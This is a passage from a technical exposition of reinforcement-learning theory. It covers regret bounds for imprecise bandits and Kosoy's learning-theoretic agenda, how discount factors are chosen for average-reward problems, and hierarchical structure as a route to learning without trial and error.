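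The eluder dimension works poorly for easy problems, such as one where the best lever fails only one time in a thousand. The ideal there is a "first-order" bound, which shrinks with the best achievable loss. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove that the standard analysis can't give such bounds, because the dimension is too large even for the common class of generalised linear models. They restrict the dimension to a smaller part of the class and obtain first-order bounds, including some for reinforcement learning with a finite horizon. Kosoy's theorem uses an unrestricted dimension of this kind, so a similar change might improve the theorem in easy environments.

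**Imprecise bandits.** Here each hypothesis gives every lever a set of possible outcome distributions, scored by the worst case as before. Kosoy's thesis proves that a variant of UCB has total regret over N rounds of order

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S,

up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with N. A hypothesis has D_Z parameters and imposes D_W linear conditions on the distribution. S is the sine of the angle at which these conditions meet the boundary of the possible distributions, and R measures how ill-conditioned they are.

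The thesis also shows that any bound of this type must depend on R and S. In one class with D_Z = 2, regret under any policy grows in proportion to N until N reaches the order of R^(2/3). If R is large, learning starts very late, even though regret eventually grows at a rate of √N.

The exponent itself gets worse in another class, where each hypothesis states only that the outcome's average lies on one side of a plane in D dimensions. Regret grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), so the discounted exponent is at most 2/(D−1). With D = 101, that is 0.02, and halving a regret that falls at this rate takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many rounds. The algorithm's √N bound doesn't apply to this class because it requires the conditions to be equations, and here they are inequalities.

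When a gap g separates the hypotheses, regret grows only as ln N, but the constant can be very large. If the bird plays an unknown game in which it and its opponent each have three moves, the thesis's bound contains the factor 9^(17/3)/g, or about 255,000/g.

In their work on robust decisions, Appel and Kosoy use "learnable" in a stricter sense than the agenda's original definition. They call a class learnable if, for some power p below 1, an algorithm can keep the worst regret over the whole class from growing faster than T^p. The algorithm may depend on T. The feeder with the sign would fail this standard because its regret falls too slowly, and the class of locks of every length would fail because it has no uniform regret bound.

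Their main tool, a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much an agent may have to lose on hypotheses that it can barely distinguish from its current beliefs. A number ε sets how similar those hypotheses are, and the coefficient's behaviour for small ε limits the rate. If the cost of estimating the hypotheses is ignored, the results are:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | Best exponent in γ |
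|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem | at least 1/2 |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | between 1/4 and 1/2 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | between 1/6 and 1/4 |

The coefficient therefore shows whether regret can follow a power law, but it doesn't determine which one. In the bottom row, with c = 10 and a target regret of 0.1, the required horizon could be anywhere from 10⁸ to 10¹² rounds.

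For episodic MDPs with worst-case transitions, the paper proves a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, or 50 million for ten states and five actions. The new algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

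For robust linear bandits, a class closely related to the imprecise bandits of the thesis, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor D_Z² to D_Z, which matches the dependence in ordinary linear bandits.

### Discounting as a tool for average reward

Discounts also appear in work on undiscounted problems. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the states that can follow it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ when there is a discount, but the error may not shrink at all without one.

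A policy that is optimal at γ has a long-run average reward within B(1−γ) of the best, so discounting adds at most about BT(1−γ) to the regret over T steps. If the designer sets 1−γ to 1/√T, this added regret is at most about B√T, which grows no faster with T than the usual regret from learning. An agent with a million steps would then plan with γ = 0.999. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, from 2024, uses discounted value iteration in this way. Its algorithm has total regret of order dD√T in communicating MDPs, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter and d is the number of features that describe the transitions.

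The discount needed to find a policy within a chosen distance of the best average reward depends on the bias span, B. With B = 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, the argument calls for γ = 0.9998. A designer may not know B, and *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* proves that no function of B and the numbers of states and actions bounds the number of samples needed to estimate B. That paper's algorithm estimates the diameter instead.

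These results don't imply low regret at the discount used for planning. An agent that plans with horizon h = √T may lose B√T = Bh seeds in total, so if B is at least 1, it could earn nothing in its first h steps. If the agent's rewards really have a horizon of a million steps, the designer should set T to about a million and let the agent plan with a horizon of about 1,000.

Other work keeps γ fixed but adds up regret along the agent's path:

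Σ [V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t)], with t running from 0 to T−1.

Each term in the average is the best value attainable from the current history minus the value the agent goes on to achieve. Kosoy's regret is the first term alone. If a bird goes straight to Hell, its first term is 1 and the rest are 0, so its average over T steps tends to zero as T grows, even though its Kosoy regret is 1.

*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* achieves the best worst-case rate for this sum. In normalised units, the rate is of order √(SATh), up to logarithms. Since each term is at most 1, the bound is trivial until T exceeds SAh. With ten states and five actions, that takes 50 horizons, by which time discounting from the first step leaves almost no weight on the steps that remain.

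*Dimensional regret without resets* measures regret from the start with a sum. At the beginning of each interval, it takes the difference in value between acting optimally throughout and following the sampled policy for that interval before acting optimally. It discounts these differences back to step 0 and adds them up. The sum counts each mistake once, including all its later consequences, so the fall into Hell adds the full loss of 1.

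### Beyond trial and error

A designer who has to choose γ needs to consider the rate at which regret falls, but someone who only wants to know which classes are learnable can ignore it, and may have to. The theorem on countable classes joins different families at thresholds that may be arbitrarily close to one, so it gives no rate even when every finite subset has a good one.

Kosoy thinks the known rates also have the wrong form. In the 2018 agenda, she objects that the number of steps needed to learn is a large multiple of either the time between resets or the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. For example, the standard regret bound for episodic MDPs is of order √(HSAT) over T steps. With ten states and five actions, an average regret of 0.1 then takes about 5,000 episodes, or 5,000 years if each episode lasts a year. Her own bound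 for MDPs without traps has the same form, since the required horizon grows roughly with the square of the bias span.

Such bounds suit an agent that can tolerate repeated failure. Kosoy argues that an agent with a good model should be able to extrapolate without waiting for the world to go through a full cycle. She expects this especially of a superintelligent system, which should be able to succeed at a major task on the first attempt.

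She looks for the missing structure in hierarchies. In a hierarchy of time scales, fast processes settle before slow ones change, so the agent can plan over the slow ones without following every detail. In a spatial hierarchy, the world consists of cells that mostly affect their neighbours. In a hierarchy of information, the agent first learns which broad kind of world it is in and then narrows this down, which makes later learning faster. She expects these structures to yield bounds that don't depend on trial and error, but this is still a conjecture.

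In the spatial case, D_loc can depend heavily on how the world is described. If 20 cells with two states each can all change at once, there are about a million possible next states, and D_loc can be nearly as large. *Dimensional regret without resets* suggests splitting each step into 20 smaller ones, each of which determines a single cell. Each prediction then concerns only two possible next states, so D_loc is at most 2. The horizon and the bias span both become about 20 times as long in steps, but this increase is small compared with the possible reduction in D_loc.

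Structure can't remove every large constant. In general, a regret bound can't be polynomial in both the diameter and K, the length of the shortest description of the environment. Kosoy's 2023 version of the agenda shows this with a password game, which works much like the feeder with a code but uses n bits. The diameter is n+1 and K is about n, but finding the password takes about 2^n steps.

Her proposed remedy is to separate what an agent can learn by finding patterns from what it can only guess. A password is random, so intelligence would not shorten the search. If P of the K bits describe structure, she hopes for a bound that is polynomial in P and exponential only in the remaining K−P bits. An agent in a highly structured world could then learn quickly even if the world's full description were long. Proving such a bound remains an open problem.
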